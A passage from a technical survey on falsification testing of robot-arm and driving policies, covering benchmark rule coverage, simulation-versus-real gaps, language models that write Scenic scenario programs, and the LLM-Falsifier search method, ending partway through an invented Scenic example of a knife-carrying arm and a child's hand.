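Six of SafeManip's 20 rules never apply on LIBERO, whose scenes have no taps, push buttons or raw food. In ManiGuard, the off-the-shelf policies appeared safe in 78 to 83 percent of runs, but in half to four-fifths of those runs the arm never touched a relevant object. Inaction can also hide a decline in safety. When the researchers moved the jar that the fine-tuned π0.5 had to close and carry, violations fell from 30 to 27 of 78 runs. But the arm touched the jar in only 40 runs, down from 77, so the violation rate among runs with contact rose from 39 to 67 percent.

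A falsifier needs a different score for runs in which the trigger doesn't occur. For the cup, this score could be 1 plus the distance in metres from the gripper to the cup or, once the arm has picked up the cup, from the cup to its target. On a table where every edge margin is below 1 metre, these runs would always score higher than runs in which the arm releases the cup. The search would first look for scenes in which the arm carries the cup to the target and releases it, then for scenes in which it releases the cup too near the edge.

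Testers who report that they found no counterexample should also report how often the rule applied. A tester needs 299 runs without a failure to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. If the arm touches the cup in only 41 percent of runs, as the off-the-shelf π0.5 did with ManiGuard's objects, the tester needs about 720 runs to draw the same conclusion about runs with contact.

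### The need for exact simulator state

Both benchmarks compute their conditions from information that only a simulator has, including the exact position of every object and a complete list of contacts. This helps falsification in simulation because the monitor can use perfect information while the policy sees only camera images. On a real arm, the same rules would depend on estimates. SafeManip treats an object as moving if its speed exceeds 5 cm/s, which is 2.5 mm per frame, so a camera tracker whose estimates jump by 3 mm between frames would make a resting cup appear to move. Averaging over several frames would help, but would also delay detecting a real fall.

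Peng and colleagues compared simulation with a physical Franka arm on two tasks, using three fine-tuned policies under original and altered conditions. A human operator judged the physical runs because the monitor couldn't. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates. In the clutter task, the monitor found no violations in 180 simulated runs, while the operator counted 57 in 180 physical runs. Nearly all of those 57 occurred after the researchers had moved objects or changed their appearance.

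The operator may have been stricter than the monitor, which allows objects in dry clutter tasks to tilt by up to 45 degrees. The simulator may also have made the objects too stable. The physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, so the comparison can't separate these explanations. Recording the largest tilt in each simulated run would help. Tilts just under the limit would suggest that the operator was stricter, while objects that hardly moved would suggest that the simulator made them too stable.

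## Language models that write Scenic programs

A language model can turn an English description, such as "a knife lies close to a glass on the left half of the table", into a Scenic program, so the tester needs to learn less Scenic. The tester can read the program, correct it, and sample thousands of scenes from it, which is an advantage over having the model choose test inputs directly, as some researchers do.

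The studies below all concern driving. LIBERO-Infinity generates Scenic programs for robot arms, but from structured task files rather than English. The driving results are therefore only indirect evidence of how well a language model would write a Scenic program for a kitchen scene.

Scenic is difficult for language models because their training data contains so little of it. *Generating Probabilistic Scenario Programs from Natural Language* (Elmaaroufi, Shankar and colleagues, 2024) reports that there were fewer than 30 public Scenic programs. By comparison, OpenAI trained its early coding model Codex on 159 GB of Python.

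### The compile-and-repair loop

Miceli-Barone, Lascarides and Innes (2023), in *Dialogue-based generation of self-driving simulation scenarios using Large Language Models*, built an early system of this kind with GPT-4. (Craig Innes also co-developed ProbRobScene.) It works as follows:

1. The prompt explains what Scenic is and gives about 12 worked examples, each a description followed by its program.
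2. The user adds a new description of one or two sentences, and the model writes a program for it.
3. Scenic compiles the program, draws a scene and runs it in CARLA, a driving simulator.
4. If any of this fails, the software sends the error message back to the model along with the faulty program, and the model writes a new version. It gets up to five attempts.
5. Once a program runs, the user watches several simulations and either accepts the program or types a comment, which starts another round.

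The researchers tested the system on 16 scenarios. GPT-4 got five right at the first attempt, one more after receiving an error message, and another two after receiving the user's comments, for a total of eight. Further attempts didn't help. With so few scenarios, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 25 to 75 percent. One of the researchers was the only judge of the results.

Error messages don't catch a program that runs but produces the wrong scenario, as happened in one of the failures. The description was of a car turning left at an intersection and stopping suddenly for a pedestrian. The first program ran without errors, but the pedestrian walked parallel to the car on the wrong side of the road, so the two could never meet. After the user asked for the pedestrian to cross in front of the car, the next version made the car stop, but it set off again too soon and usually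 hit the pedestrian. In the version after that, the car stopped and never moved again. After two more comments, the program no longer ran.

### Four levels of correctness

A generated program can be correct at four levels. The table shows invented mistakes in programs written for a request for a knife close to a glass on the left half of a tabletop.

| Level | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|
| The program compiles | It says "new Knife near glass", but Scenic has no "near" specifier |
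| Scenes can be drawn from it | It requires the centres of the knife and the glass to be within 2 cm of each other, so the two always overlap |
| The scenes match the description | It puts the glass on the left as seen from the wrong side of the table |
| The probabilities are sensible | It sets the gap with Uniform(0.02, 0.20) instead of Range, so the gap is always 2 or 20 cm |

Compiling is a weak test of a generated Scenic program. Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) point out in *David vs. Goliath* that a file containing only comments would pass. They also summarise a study in which Xu fine-tuned a small model to write programs that recreate recorded crashes. The model's programs compiled 99.9 percent of the time, but only 58.7 percent of those that compiled produced a simulation.

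The automatic part of the loop can correct only mistakes that cause an error message. Scenic reports an error if the code is invalid or if it can't find a valid scene within its limit on draws, but not if the glass is on the wrong side of the table or the gap takes only two values.

A repair can also make a program worse. Miceli-Barone and colleagues saw programs with constraints so tight that the sampler stopped without finding a valid scene. The easiest fix is to delete a constraint. If the model deletes the requirement that the knife be close to the glass, Scenic will sample scenes easily, but most of them will lack the hazard.

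### Turning crash reports into programs

Elmaaroufi and colleagues collected from California's Department of Motor Vehicles more than 500 reports of crashes involving self-driving cars. Their system, ScenicNL, turns such reports into Scenic programs. A report rarely gives every speed and distance, so a Scenic program can use a distribution in place of each missing number.

ScenicNL separates reasoning about the crash from writing the code:

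1. The model plays three crash experts who each list the relevant objects, then agree on a final list. For a collision between a cyclist and a stationary car, one "expert" listed the car's rear fender and another listed the intersection. The final list kept only the car and the bicycle.
2. The model writes questions about what the report leaves out, such as the weather or the speed of the bicycle.
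3. The "experts" answer the questions, giving a probability distribution where the report doesn't settle the matter.
4. The model writes the program in parts: constants, behaviours and spatial relations. Software restricts what it can output and supplies similar examples.
5. Scenic checks each part separately and returns any error message to the model. The software then joins the parts and runs the whole program, again returning errors.

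In one program, the model used the correct name for a truck but left out the quotation marks around it, so Scenic reported that "vehicle" was not defined. The model fixed the mistake after it was given the error message. Checking parts of a program separately makes such mistakes easier to locate.

In the first version of the paper, 90 percent of ScenicNL's programs were syntactically correct, compared with 0 to 26 percent for seven simpler methods. The simpler methods lacked both compiler feedback and staged reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how much the feedback contributed. ScenicNL took almost two minutes per program, while the others took at most eight seconds.

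People who know Scenic also rated the programs for accuracy, but only those for easy reports with one moving road user. ScenicNL's programs scored 4.1 out of 5. Just adding retrieved examples to the prompt produced programs that scored 3.9, though only 1 percent of them compiled. ScenicNL therefore made programs much more likely to run, but only slightly more faithful to the report.

The raters also scored how fully each program used Scenic's features, including its distributions, but that score doesn't measure whether the distributions are realistic. The model set the cyclist's speed to Normal(10, 1). Scenic's driving library measures speed in metres per second, so the cyclist would usually ride at 29 to 43 km/h, which is fast for a city intersection. A car and a truck in another of the paper's examples also have a speed of 10, so the number looks more like a default than an estimate.

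### Retrieving code that people have checked

Another way to avoid invalid code is to let the model write descriptions and take the code from a library. In *ChatScene*, Zhang, Xu and Li (2024) split driving programs into four parts: the map and other settings, the behaviour of the other road user, the shape of the road, and the starting positions. The settings hardly change, so the researchers built a database of code fragments for each of the other three. They started with examples from Scenic's repository, had GPT-4 write more, and corrected each new fragment by hand.

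To create a test, the model describes a hazard, such as a car in front that brakes suddenly, and splits the description into the three parts. A second model converts each part into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each part, the software retrieves the fragment whose description has the most similar numbers. It then joins the three fragments into a program.

ChatScene can produce only hazards for which its database has code. Its search always returns the most similar fragment, even if none fits well. Bauerfeind and colleagues reused 40 ChatScene programs and found that the code often didn't match its description, so they had to correct the descriptions or rewrite the programs.

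To measure how dangerous the scenes were, Zhang and colleagues tested three cars trained by reinforcement learning in eight types of traffic situation. The cars crashed in 83.1 percent of ChatScene's scenes, compared with 67.6 percent for the best of four other methods. The researchers selected the scenes for difficulty, so neither figure is a failure rate for the cars. For each hazard and route, ChatScene ran 50 simulations with a separate car and kept the two worst crashes.

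ChatScene also changes the ranges in its programs during those 50 simulations, using a method that resembles the cross-entropy method. After every ten simulations, it computes the mean and standard deviation of each value in the crashes so far, then limits the range to one standard deviation on either side of the mean. If the crashes have a mean speed of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.5, a range of 0 to 10 becomes 5.5 to 8.5.

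However, the range shrinks even if speed makes no difference. If crashes are spread evenly across speeds from 0 to 10, the first update narrows the range to about 2.1 to 7.9, and the search stops testing the slowest and fastest cars. To estimate a failure rate, a tester would have to go back to the original ranges.

Retraining a car on ChatScene's scenes from eight of the ten routes reduced its crash rate on the other two from 55.9 percent to 4.3 percent. The test scenes came from all five methods. Retraining on scenes from the best of the other methods reduced the crash rate to 13.5 percent.

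### Comparing models of different sizes

Bauerfeind and colleagues compared 13 models on the same task. They assembled 146 pairs of descriptions and programs: 77 based on Scenic's own examples, 40 from ChatScene, and 29 from a template with varying details. They set aside 30 pairs for testing: ten easy, ten medium and ten hard. They rated difficulty by features of the code, such as its length and the number of moving road users.

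The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and nine open models that testers can run on their own computers. The researchers tried 14 kinds of prompt with each. As they describe it, the software didn't return Scenic's error messages to the model, so the model couldn't use them to repair its programs. The table shows eight of the models, each with its best prompt.

| Model | Compiled | Produced a simulation |
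|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5Coder, 1.5 billion parameters | 90% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5Coder, 14 billion | 83% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73% | 53% |
| CodeLlama, 34 billion | 73% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5Coder, 0.5 billion | 17% | 17% |

With 30 test cases, a gap of ten percentage points is only three programs and could easily be due to chance. The figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers appear to have picked each model's best prompt using the same 30 cases.

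The prompt mattered more than the size of the model. When the prompt contained only a description, none of GPT-4o's programs compiled. With three worked examples, 37 percent compiled, and with three examples chosen for their similarity to the description, 67 percent did. Adding reasoning steps and Scenic documentation raised this to 87 percent, at a cost of about 2 US cents per program.

Eleven researchers with experience in the automotive field then watched simulations from five of the models and read the code. They scored GPT-4o highest among the models, at 52.8 out of 100, and gave the original programs 93.8. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 88 percent of GPT-4o's score. The 1.5-billion-parameter version, which had the highest compile rate, scored lower than both because its simulations often left out important elements or added unrequested ones. Gemini's few simulations were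 good, but most were of easy scenes in which little moved.

Together, the five models earned 67 percent of the available points on easy scenarios, 47 percent on medium ones and 24 percent on hard ones.

Expert reviews take time, so Bauerfeind and colleagues also tested whether a program's similarity to the reference code could replace their ratings. For individual programs, the best similarity measure had a correlation of only 0.34 with the experts' ratings. A correct program can use different code from the reference, and a program that differs from it by one word can put a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road. Similarity is therefore a poor way to check whether a particular program is correct.

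All four commercial models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well write better Scenic. But even if more of their programs compile, the scenes may not match the descriptions any better.

### Programs that still need corrections

*ScenicRules*, the driving benchmark from February 2026, includes 27 near-accident scenarios based on California crash reports. Its method for writing programs is simpler than ScenicNL's. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives a single prompt that describes the sections of a Scenic program, lists the permitted commands and gives three worked examples. It writes a program in about 30 seconds.

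The developers say people typically had to make only minor corrections to the programs, but they don't report how many programs needed correcting. The remaining errors were mostly in complicated spatial relations and behaviours, the parts of a program that define the hazard.

Two newer papers, both about driving, try to give the model more information. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) uses the diagrams in crash reports as well as the text, because a diagram can show positions that the text leaves out. *Chat2Scenic* (2026) combines retrieved examples with repeated revision.

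### Which levels the studies measured

| Study | Program compiles | Scenes can be drawn | Scenes match the description | Probabilities are sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Checked in the loop | Checked in the loop | 8 of 16, judged by one researcher | Not measured |
| Elmaaroufi and colleagues | 90% | Checked, no rate given | 4.1 out of 5, easy reports only | Only whether programs use distributions |
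| Zhang and colleagues | Fragments corrected by hand | No rate given | Not measured | Not measured, ranges shifted towards crashes |
| Bauerfeind and colleagues | 17 to 90% | 17 to 83% | 52.8 out of 100 for the best model | Not measured |
| *ScenicRules* | Corrected by hand, no rate given | No rate given | Corrected by hand, no rate given | Not measured |

Automatic checks of whether scenes match their descriptions are at an early stage. Elmaaroufi and colleagues found in early trials that GPT-4's vision model could judge the simulations adequately, but they left it out because they hadn't decided where in the system to use its feedback. Bauerfeind and colleagues summarise work by Miao and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to turn driving videos into Scenic programs. Miao's system compares the simulation with the video in ten categories and revises the program, and it succeeded with 64 percent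 of 50 videos.

None of the five studies tested whether the probabilities were realistic. Realistic probabilities matter more for estimating a failure rate than for finding a counterexample, provided the ranges include the dangerous values. Plotting sampled scenes would catch crude mistakes, but checking whether the probabilities match how people reach across a table would require measurements of people.

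### From roads to tabletops

In driving programs, the map supplies much of the spatial detail. A program can pick a random four-way intersection, choose one of the lanes leading into it, and place a car on the centre line. The map then determines the car's position, heading and possible turns. A large part of the *ScenicRules* prompt describes roads, lanes and ready-made driving behaviours. A kitchen counter has no comparable map of where a knife usually lies or which way its handle points, so the model has to specify both. More of the program then consists of spatial relations, and *ScenicRules* still found errors in those.

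Those relations are also more complicated indoors. Cars stand on the road, but a glass can stand on a tray, inside a cupboard or on a stack of plates. A scene can also match its description at the start but not a moment later, for example if the program balances a knife on the rim of a bowl and the knife falls. Scenic checks whether objects overlap, but not whether they will stay in place. A tester could add that check to the repair loop by running the simulator for two seconds with the robot switched off. If an object moved more than a centimetre, the software would return an error message to the model.

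ScenicNL replaces each object in a report with the closest one in CARLA's object library. If a household simulator had no bread knife, the same method might substitute a butter knife, and the program would run without the hazard.

Behaviours may be the hardest part to write. The driving library has ready-made behaviours for following a lane or changing lanes, whereas the RoboSuite prototype has only four, all for the robot arm. A model asked for a reaching hand might call a command that doesn't exist, which Zhang and colleagues say is a common mistake. The error message would reveal the mistake, but rewriting the program can't add a command that the simulator's interface lacks.

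Retrieval would also have fewer similar examples to draw on for household scenes. In the comparison of 13 models, such examples were easy to find because many of the programs shared a source or template. Someone would first have to write a comparable collection for household scenes in Scenic 3 syntax.

Many useful tabletop tests begin with a still arrangement of objects, and the models did best on simple scenes. A tester could let a model write that arrangement and then program the hand's movement manually.

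The tester could also have the model fill in a short form, which ordinary software would then turn into a program. *ScenicRules* uses such software for its 200 common scenarios, with a form that lists the map, the road users, their manoeuvres and their relative positions. For a tabletop scene, the form could have fields for the objects, what each one stands on and the distances between them. This would prevent the model from inventing specifiers, but also from describing any hazard for which the form had no field.

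## A language model as the falsifier

A language model can also choose the test inputs itself, instead of writing a program that describes them. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, whose simulated car illustrated the falsification problem earlier, built LLM-Falsifier, which uses a general-purpose language model as the optimiser. Their tests don't involve a robot arm, but they directly measure how well a language model can search for a low robustness value.

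### One input at a time

LLM-Falsifier runs the usual falsification loop, using a language model to generate each new input. In the car example, the speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The model outputs ten numbers, one for each control point of the throttle and brake, spread over 50 seconds. If the simulated car meets this requirement, the software adds the input and its robustness value to the next prompt.

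The language model chooses every input, including the first, which it picks without feedback because the list of results is still empty. The method adapts Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), in which a language model proposes several candidates at a time and the software keeps only the best ones, sorted by score. LLM-Falsifier has the model propose one candidate at a time because each one requires a simulation.

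It also keeps the ten most recent results instead of the ten best, so a near miss drops out of the prompt after ten more attempts. The prompt asks for an input that differs from those listed, but the model can still repeat one from 11 runs ago.

### Four prompts

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared four versions of the prompt, each of which adds to the one before:

- *Prompt 1* numbers the inputs, gives their ranges, and lists only the robustness value of each past run.
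- *Prompt 2* adds the rule in STL and the names of the signals, so "dimension 1" becomes the throttle level at 0 seconds.
- *Prompt 3* adds output values from each past run, such as the car's speed, at the times of the control points.
- *Prompt 4* adds the *critical time*, the moment that determined the robustness value, and the output values at that moment.

In both earlier car runs, the critical time is 20 seconds, because the car was still speeding up when the time window ended. Its speed at that moment was 119.6 in the near miss (a robustness value of about +0.4) and 120.2 in the counterexample (about −0.2).

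Prompt 3 would leave this moment out, since the nearest control points are at 16.7 and 25 seconds. The throttle setting at 25 seconds affects the result even though it comes after the deadline. If it is zero, the interpolated throttle starts to fall at 16.7 seconds, and the car falls just short of 120.

The software finds the critical time by working through the formula from the outside in:

- For an atom, such as speed ≤ 120, it is the moment at which the monitor evaluates the atom.
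- "Not" leaves it unchanged.
- For "and", it is the critical time of the part with the smaller robustness value.
- For "always", the software finds the moment when the inner formula has its lowest value, then takes the inner formula's critical time at that moment. For "eventually", it uses the highest value.
- For "until", it finds the moment that gives the best result, then takes the critical time of whichever part has the smaller value there.

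The last step into the inner formula matters when operators are nested. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give the example always(0, 10) eventually(1, 3) (x ≥ 0). In their plot, the inner formula has its lowest value at 2 seconds. The window for that time runs from 3 to 5 seconds, so it doesn't include the signal at 2 seconds. Within the window, x is highest at 3 seconds, with a value of 0.6, so the critical time is 3 seconds. Lowering the signal slightly around that point reduces the score to 0.54.

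In run A of the glass problem, the safety rule had a smaller value than the task rule. If the tester joins the two rules with "and", the critical time is therefore 2 seconds, when the hand was closest. Prompt 4 would include the hand's distance at that time, 0.18 m.

### Results on 21 competition rules

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues took their test problems and most of their comparison figures from Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*. Seven tools competed that year, alongside random search:

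- ARIsTEO, FlexiFal and FReaK each fit a surrogate model.
- Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, uses Bayesian optimisation on all of a system's rules together.
- ATheNA combines the robustness value with a hand-written score. Its developers reverse-engineered each system to write these scores.
- ForeSee searches over the parts of a rule to avoid comparing quantities in different units.
- FalCAuN learns an automaton that imitates the system, then looks for violations in the automaton.

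FReaK performed best on these rules. It fits a surrogate model that computes enough extra quantities from the system's state to make the system's behaviour approximately linear. An optimiser then finds the surrogate's run with the lowest robustness value, and FReaK tries the corresponding input in the real simulator.

LLM-Falsifier used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini with high reasoning effort and Prompt 4. Every tool had ten runs per rule, but LLM-Falsifier was limited to 100 simulations per run, while the others were allowed 1,500. The ranking orders tools by the number of successful runs, then by how few simulations they needed. LLM-Falsifier came first or tied for first on 14 of the 21 rules.

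The table shows the average number of simulations in successful runs for 13 of the rules. If fewer than ten runs succeeded, the number of successful runs is in brackets.

| Rule | What it requires | Random search | FReaK | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | Car's speed stays below 120 for 20 s | none | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| AT2 | Engine speed stays below 4,750 for 10 s | 7.6 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| AT51 | After a shift into first gear, car stays in it for 2.5 s | 923.0 (1) | 8.7 | none |
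| AT54 | The same for fourth gear | 932.0 (3) | 2.4 | none |
| AT6b | If engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 s, car's speed stays below 50 for 8 s | 251.3 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| NN | Levitating magnet settles after its target moves | 38.6 | 2.0 | 97.0 (1) |
| NN-beta | The same, with a wider tolerance | not tested | 30.9 | none |
| NNx | Magnet meets three position limits in the first 3 s | not tested | 192.3 | 1.0 |
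| CC4 | Gap between two cars regularly stays at 8 or more for 5 s | none | 176.7 | 58.6 (5) |
| CC5 | A condition linking two gaps in a line of cars | 28.5 | 48.2 | 17.1 |
| CCx | All gaps in the line stay above 7.5 for 50 s | 338.1 (7) | 110.5 | 9.0 |
| F16 | Aircraft doesn't hit the ground for 15 s | not tested | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SC | Pressure in a steam condenser stays in a narrow band | not tested | 45.1 | none |

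LLM-Falsifier found a counterexample in the first simulation of every run for six rules (AT1, AT2, NNx, F16 and two about the line of cars). It found no counterexample for four other rules.

FReaK was more reliable, succeeding in all ten trials on all 21 rules, while LLM-Falsifier did so on 15. LLM-Falsifier was allowed fewer simulations, which may have hurt it on CC4, where FReaK needed 177 on average. But that limit explains little about the other five rules on which LLM-Falsifier failed at least one trial, because FReaK needed fewer than 50 simulations on each. On NN, LLM-Falsifier also did much worse than random search, which needed 38.6 simulations on average and so should succeed within 100 in about nine runs out of ten.

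Some of the 14 first places also mean less than others. LLM-Falsifier beat FReaK on AT6b by only 1.5 simulations, and its lead over random search on CC5 could easily be chance. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) excluded competition rules that random search usually broke within 75 simulations, as well as SC, because almost no tool could break it. By the same standard, ten of the 21 rules would be too easy, based on the 2025 random search results. LLM-Falsifier came first or tied for first on six of the ten rules that remain without those and SC.

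FReaK's results have improved, so the comparison is against a strong tool. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) note in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* that FReaK needed very few simulations in the 2024 competition but couldn't find a violation of the aircraft rule. A year later, it found one in every trial, using a single simulation each time.

### A second language-model falsifier

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues believe theirs is the first falsifier in which a language model uses robustness values to search, but a similar tool, GLLMPro, had already entered the 2026 competition, whose report appeared in July, about two months before their paper. According to Khandait and colleagues, GLLMPro uses GPT-5 with low reasoning effort and requests up to eight inputs at a time. Its prompt contains the rule, the signal names and past scores, and the software discards any input it has already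 tried.

GLLMPro took part only in the half of the competition where inputs jump between fixed levels, and could use the full 1,500 simulations. It also broke AT1 and AT2 with the first simulation in every trial, and it succeeded in all ten trials on AT51, AT54, NN and NN-beta, four of the rules that LLM-Falsifier had trouble with. But random search in the same half needed only about 20 simulations for AT51, where GLLMPro needed 36, and 48 for AT54, where GLLMPro needed 161, so those successes don't make GLLMPro a better tool.

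These numbers also complicate the explanation that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give for AT51 and AT54. They point out that a gear can only be a whole number, so the robustness value stays flat as the inputs change and gives the search no direction. But LLM-Falsifier quickly found violations of the same rule for second and third gear. With smooth inputs, random search succeeded in only one of ten trials on AT51 and three of ten on AT54, so the shape of the inputs probably also matters. A car that has just shifted gear may be harder to force into another shift if the throttle can't change abruptly.

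### How much the names help

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues argue that meaningful names let the language model reason about causes. If the inputs are called throttle and brake, and the rule limits speed, the model can infer that it should open the throttle and leave the brake alone. They tested the four prompts with a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, at low reasoning effort. This table uses the same notation as the last one:

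| Rule | Prompt 1: numbers | Prompt 2: rule and names | Prompt 3: output values | Prompt 4: critical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 25.2 (9) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| CC3 | 14.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AT6b | 60.2 (5) | 50.7 (9) | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| AT53 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| F16 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| NNx | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CC5 | 12.0 | 59.0 (5) | 49.5 (4) | 29.0 (7) |

AT1 and CC3 fit the explanation well. For AT6b, the output values helped more than the names. The rule is "if the engine speed stays low, then the car's speed stays low", so a counterexample needs a slow engine and a fast car. Suppose the engine reaches 4,700 and the car reaches 60 within 8 seconds. The engine part contributes +1,700 and the speed part −10. The robustness value of the whole rule is the larger of the two, +1,700, which contains no information about the car's speed. Prompt 3 lists both signals,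 so the model also receives the car's speed.

Names can't explain the model's immediate success on NNx, where it was given only numbers. On CC5, adding the rule and the names worsened its results. That rule nests several conditions, and the model may have derived a wrong plan from it and kept following that plan, whereas with only numbers it had just the scores to follow.

Prompt 2 adds the rule and the names together, so the experiment also can't separate their effects. A tester could separate them by keeping the rule but replacing each name with a letter. Swapping the throttle and brake labels would be a stricter test, because a model that relies on names should then start with full braking and correct itself only after it receives the results.

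The model's written reasoning gives some further support. For AT1, the open model gpt-oss-20b wrote, "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed," and its first input broke the rule. For a rule like AT6b, it correctly concluded that it needed a high speed early with a slow engine. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues caution that this reasoning comes from a different model than their main results, because OpenAI doesn't release the full reasoning of gpt-5-mini.

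### Starting at the extremes

According to Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, a purely numerical optimiser would rarely succeed on the first simulation, because it starts without information. Corso and colleagues report that one tool in the 2019 competition needed only one simulation on some problems, but it had been trained first. The language model has the advantage of needing no training on the system under test.

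But a much simpler method might do almost as well on some of these rules. A tester could first hold each input at its minimum or maximum for the whole run, and try every combination. With a throttle and a brake, that takes four simulations, one of which breaks AT1. ATheNA's hand-written scores for the other five rules that LLM-Falsifier broke immediately also favour high or low inputs.

AT1 is hard for numerical tools because its counterexamples lie in a tiny corner of the search space. Even full throttle with no braking breaks the rule by only 0.2, so an input close to full throttle may not break it. ATheNA's score for AT1 rewards high throttle and light braking, yet the tool failed in all ten trials. The language model avoids this difficulty by writing exactly 100 for throttle and 0 for braking. A tendency to choose round or extreme numbers could also explain why it succeeded immediately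 on NNx without any names. Comparing it with a search that starts at the extremes would show how much the model's knowledge of cars adds.

### Benchmarks that the model may have met in training

The car model and its rules come from a 2015 paper, and competition reports have been online since 2017. The language models' training data could therefore have included the benchmarks, and perhaps discussions of how to falsify them. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues don't address this possibility.

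The improvement from Prompt 1 to Prompt 2 doesn't settle the question, because the names help a model reason about a car but would also help it recognise a famous benchmark. Even Prompt 1 contains a clue, the unusual brake range of 0 to 325. Still, gpt-5-nano needed 25 simulations for AT1 with Prompt 1, so it evidently didn't recognise the problem from its ranges or couldn't use what it remembered.

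Memory seems unnecessary for AT1, since anyone who has driven a car could suggest full throttle, but it is a more serious concern for the complicated rules. The 2025 competition report describes which inputs ATheNA's developers aimed for on each rule, including specific throttle settings for AT51. The GPT-5 models can't have learned from that edition, because OpenAI released them in August 2025 and the report appeared in December. A newer model might have, and a good score on these rules would then be weaker evidence of its ability to search.

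A fair test would use a system that has never been described online, or a changed version of a known one. For example, the tester could alter the car so that full throttle makes its wheels spin and a gentler start is faster. A model that is repeating the published answer would keep proposing full throttle, while one that uses the feedback should move away from it.

### Larger models and slower answers

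Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also used the full prompt to compare gpt-5-mini at high reasoning effort with gpt-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b at low effort. gpt-5-mini was clearly better on some difficult rules. It broke CCx in all ten runs, while one of the other models broke it once and the other never did. It also broke CC4 in five runs, and the others never did. But gpt-oss-20b needed about half as many simulations as gpt-5-mini to break CC5, and it was the only model to break AT54, which it did in one run. Because both the model and the reasoning effort changed, it's unclear which made the difference. All three models are more than a year old, and newer ones may need fewer attempts.

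The extra reasoning takes time. On the car, each round took an average of 82 seconds with gpt-5-mini, 11 with gpt-5-nano and 4 with gpt-oss-20b. The whole evaluation cost about 100 dollars. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues acknowledge that running fewer simulations doesn't necessarily make the search faster or cheaper, and they recommend the method mainly for slow simulators.

On AT6a, a variant of AT6b, gpt-5-mini needed 3.3 simulations and random search needed 74.4. The language model takes about four and a half minutes to generate its answers, so random search finishes first if each simulation takes one second. The two methods take the same time at about 4 seconds per simulation. At the 19.8 seconds that Wang and colleagues measured for a simulated robot task, random search would take almost 25 minutes and the language model less than 6.

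That calculation assumes one simulation at a time. Isaac Sim can run many copies of an arm at once, and random search could use all of them, but LLM-Falsifier has to wait for each result before it proposes the next input. GLLMPro's batches of up to eight would reduce this disadvantage.

### What would change with a robot arm

The quantities in a manipulation test usually have meaningful names. For the glass problem, the prompt could list the hand's entry point, direction, speed and starting time, along with the rule about staying 0.15 m away. After run A, the prompt would also include the result that the hand came within 0.18 m at 2 seconds. If the arm had just passed that spot, a language model might start the hand slightly earlier. A numerical optimiser would have to learn from the scores how the starting time relates to the near miss.

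The critical time is when the margin was smallest, which may be later than the mistake that caused the failure. If an arm drops a glass at 4 seconds because it gripped the rim badly at 1 second, Prompt 4 would point to the drop. To find the bad grip, the model would also need the finger positions during the grasp.

Language models may be more useful for choosing objects. Elimelech and colleagues criticised falsifiers that assume every input is a number, and a language model can choose between a mug and a knife without converting them into numbers. But LLM-Falsifier uses the language model only to choose numbers within ranges, so its results give no evidence either way.

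The language model starts with extreme values, which could be a drawback in tabletop manipulation. Full throttle is a valid test of a car, but a cube at the far corner of the table may be out of the arm's reach, as in some of the two-arm handovers. The tester would have to exclude such scenes first.

Learned policies also fail in places that a language model would have no reason to suspect from the names, such as the corner of failures in the puck-sliding task. A camera-guided policy may fail because of a reflection on a glass, which a list of positions wouldn't show. The language model then has to rely on the scores, and its results on NN suggest that it can do worse than random search in such cases.

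Many manipulation benchmarks report only success or failure, which would give the language model even less guidance than the flat scores of the gear rules. Policies can also behave differently when they repeat the same scene, as π0.5 did in the RedVLA tests. LLM-Falsifier lists one result per input, so one lucky run could steer the model away from a dangerous scene. Running each scene several times and listing the average would help, but five runs per scene would cancel most of the reduction in simulations.

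## Combining a language model, a scenario program and a falsifier

A language model can generate a scenario in which a child reaches across the counter while a robot arm is carrying a knife, but it can't measure how close the blade would come to the child's hand. A falsifier can search for the most dangerous moment for the hand to appear, but only if the scenario program includes a hand. Combining all three could make it possible to test hazards that the tester never thought of. The main design decision is which choices to assign to each part.

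### A knife, a drawer and a child's hand

The following example and its numbers are invented. An arm has to take a knife from a kitchen counter and put it in an open drawer. A tester uses a language model as a *scenario proposer*, prompting it for what could make this task dangerous. The model generates a scenario in which a child standing at the counter reaches over the edge while the arm is carrying the knife.

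The answer leaves open when and where the hand appears, and where the knife lies. The program turns these into three parameters for the falsifier to search:

```
model kitchen                       # invented library
param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'     # cross-entropy search

arrival = VerifaiRange(0.5, 6.0)    # s, when the hand crosses the edge
hand_x = VerifaiRange(-0.5, 0.5)    # m, where along the edge it crosses
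knife_x = VerifaiRange(-0.3, 0.3)   # m, where along the counter the knife lies

behavior Stay():
    while True:
        wait

behavior ReachOver(delay):
    do Stay() for delay seconds
    while True:
        take MoveHandAction(0.4)    # m/s, straight ahead

ego = new Arm with behavior RunPolicy()
knife = new Knife at (knife_x, 0.1, 1.0), on counter
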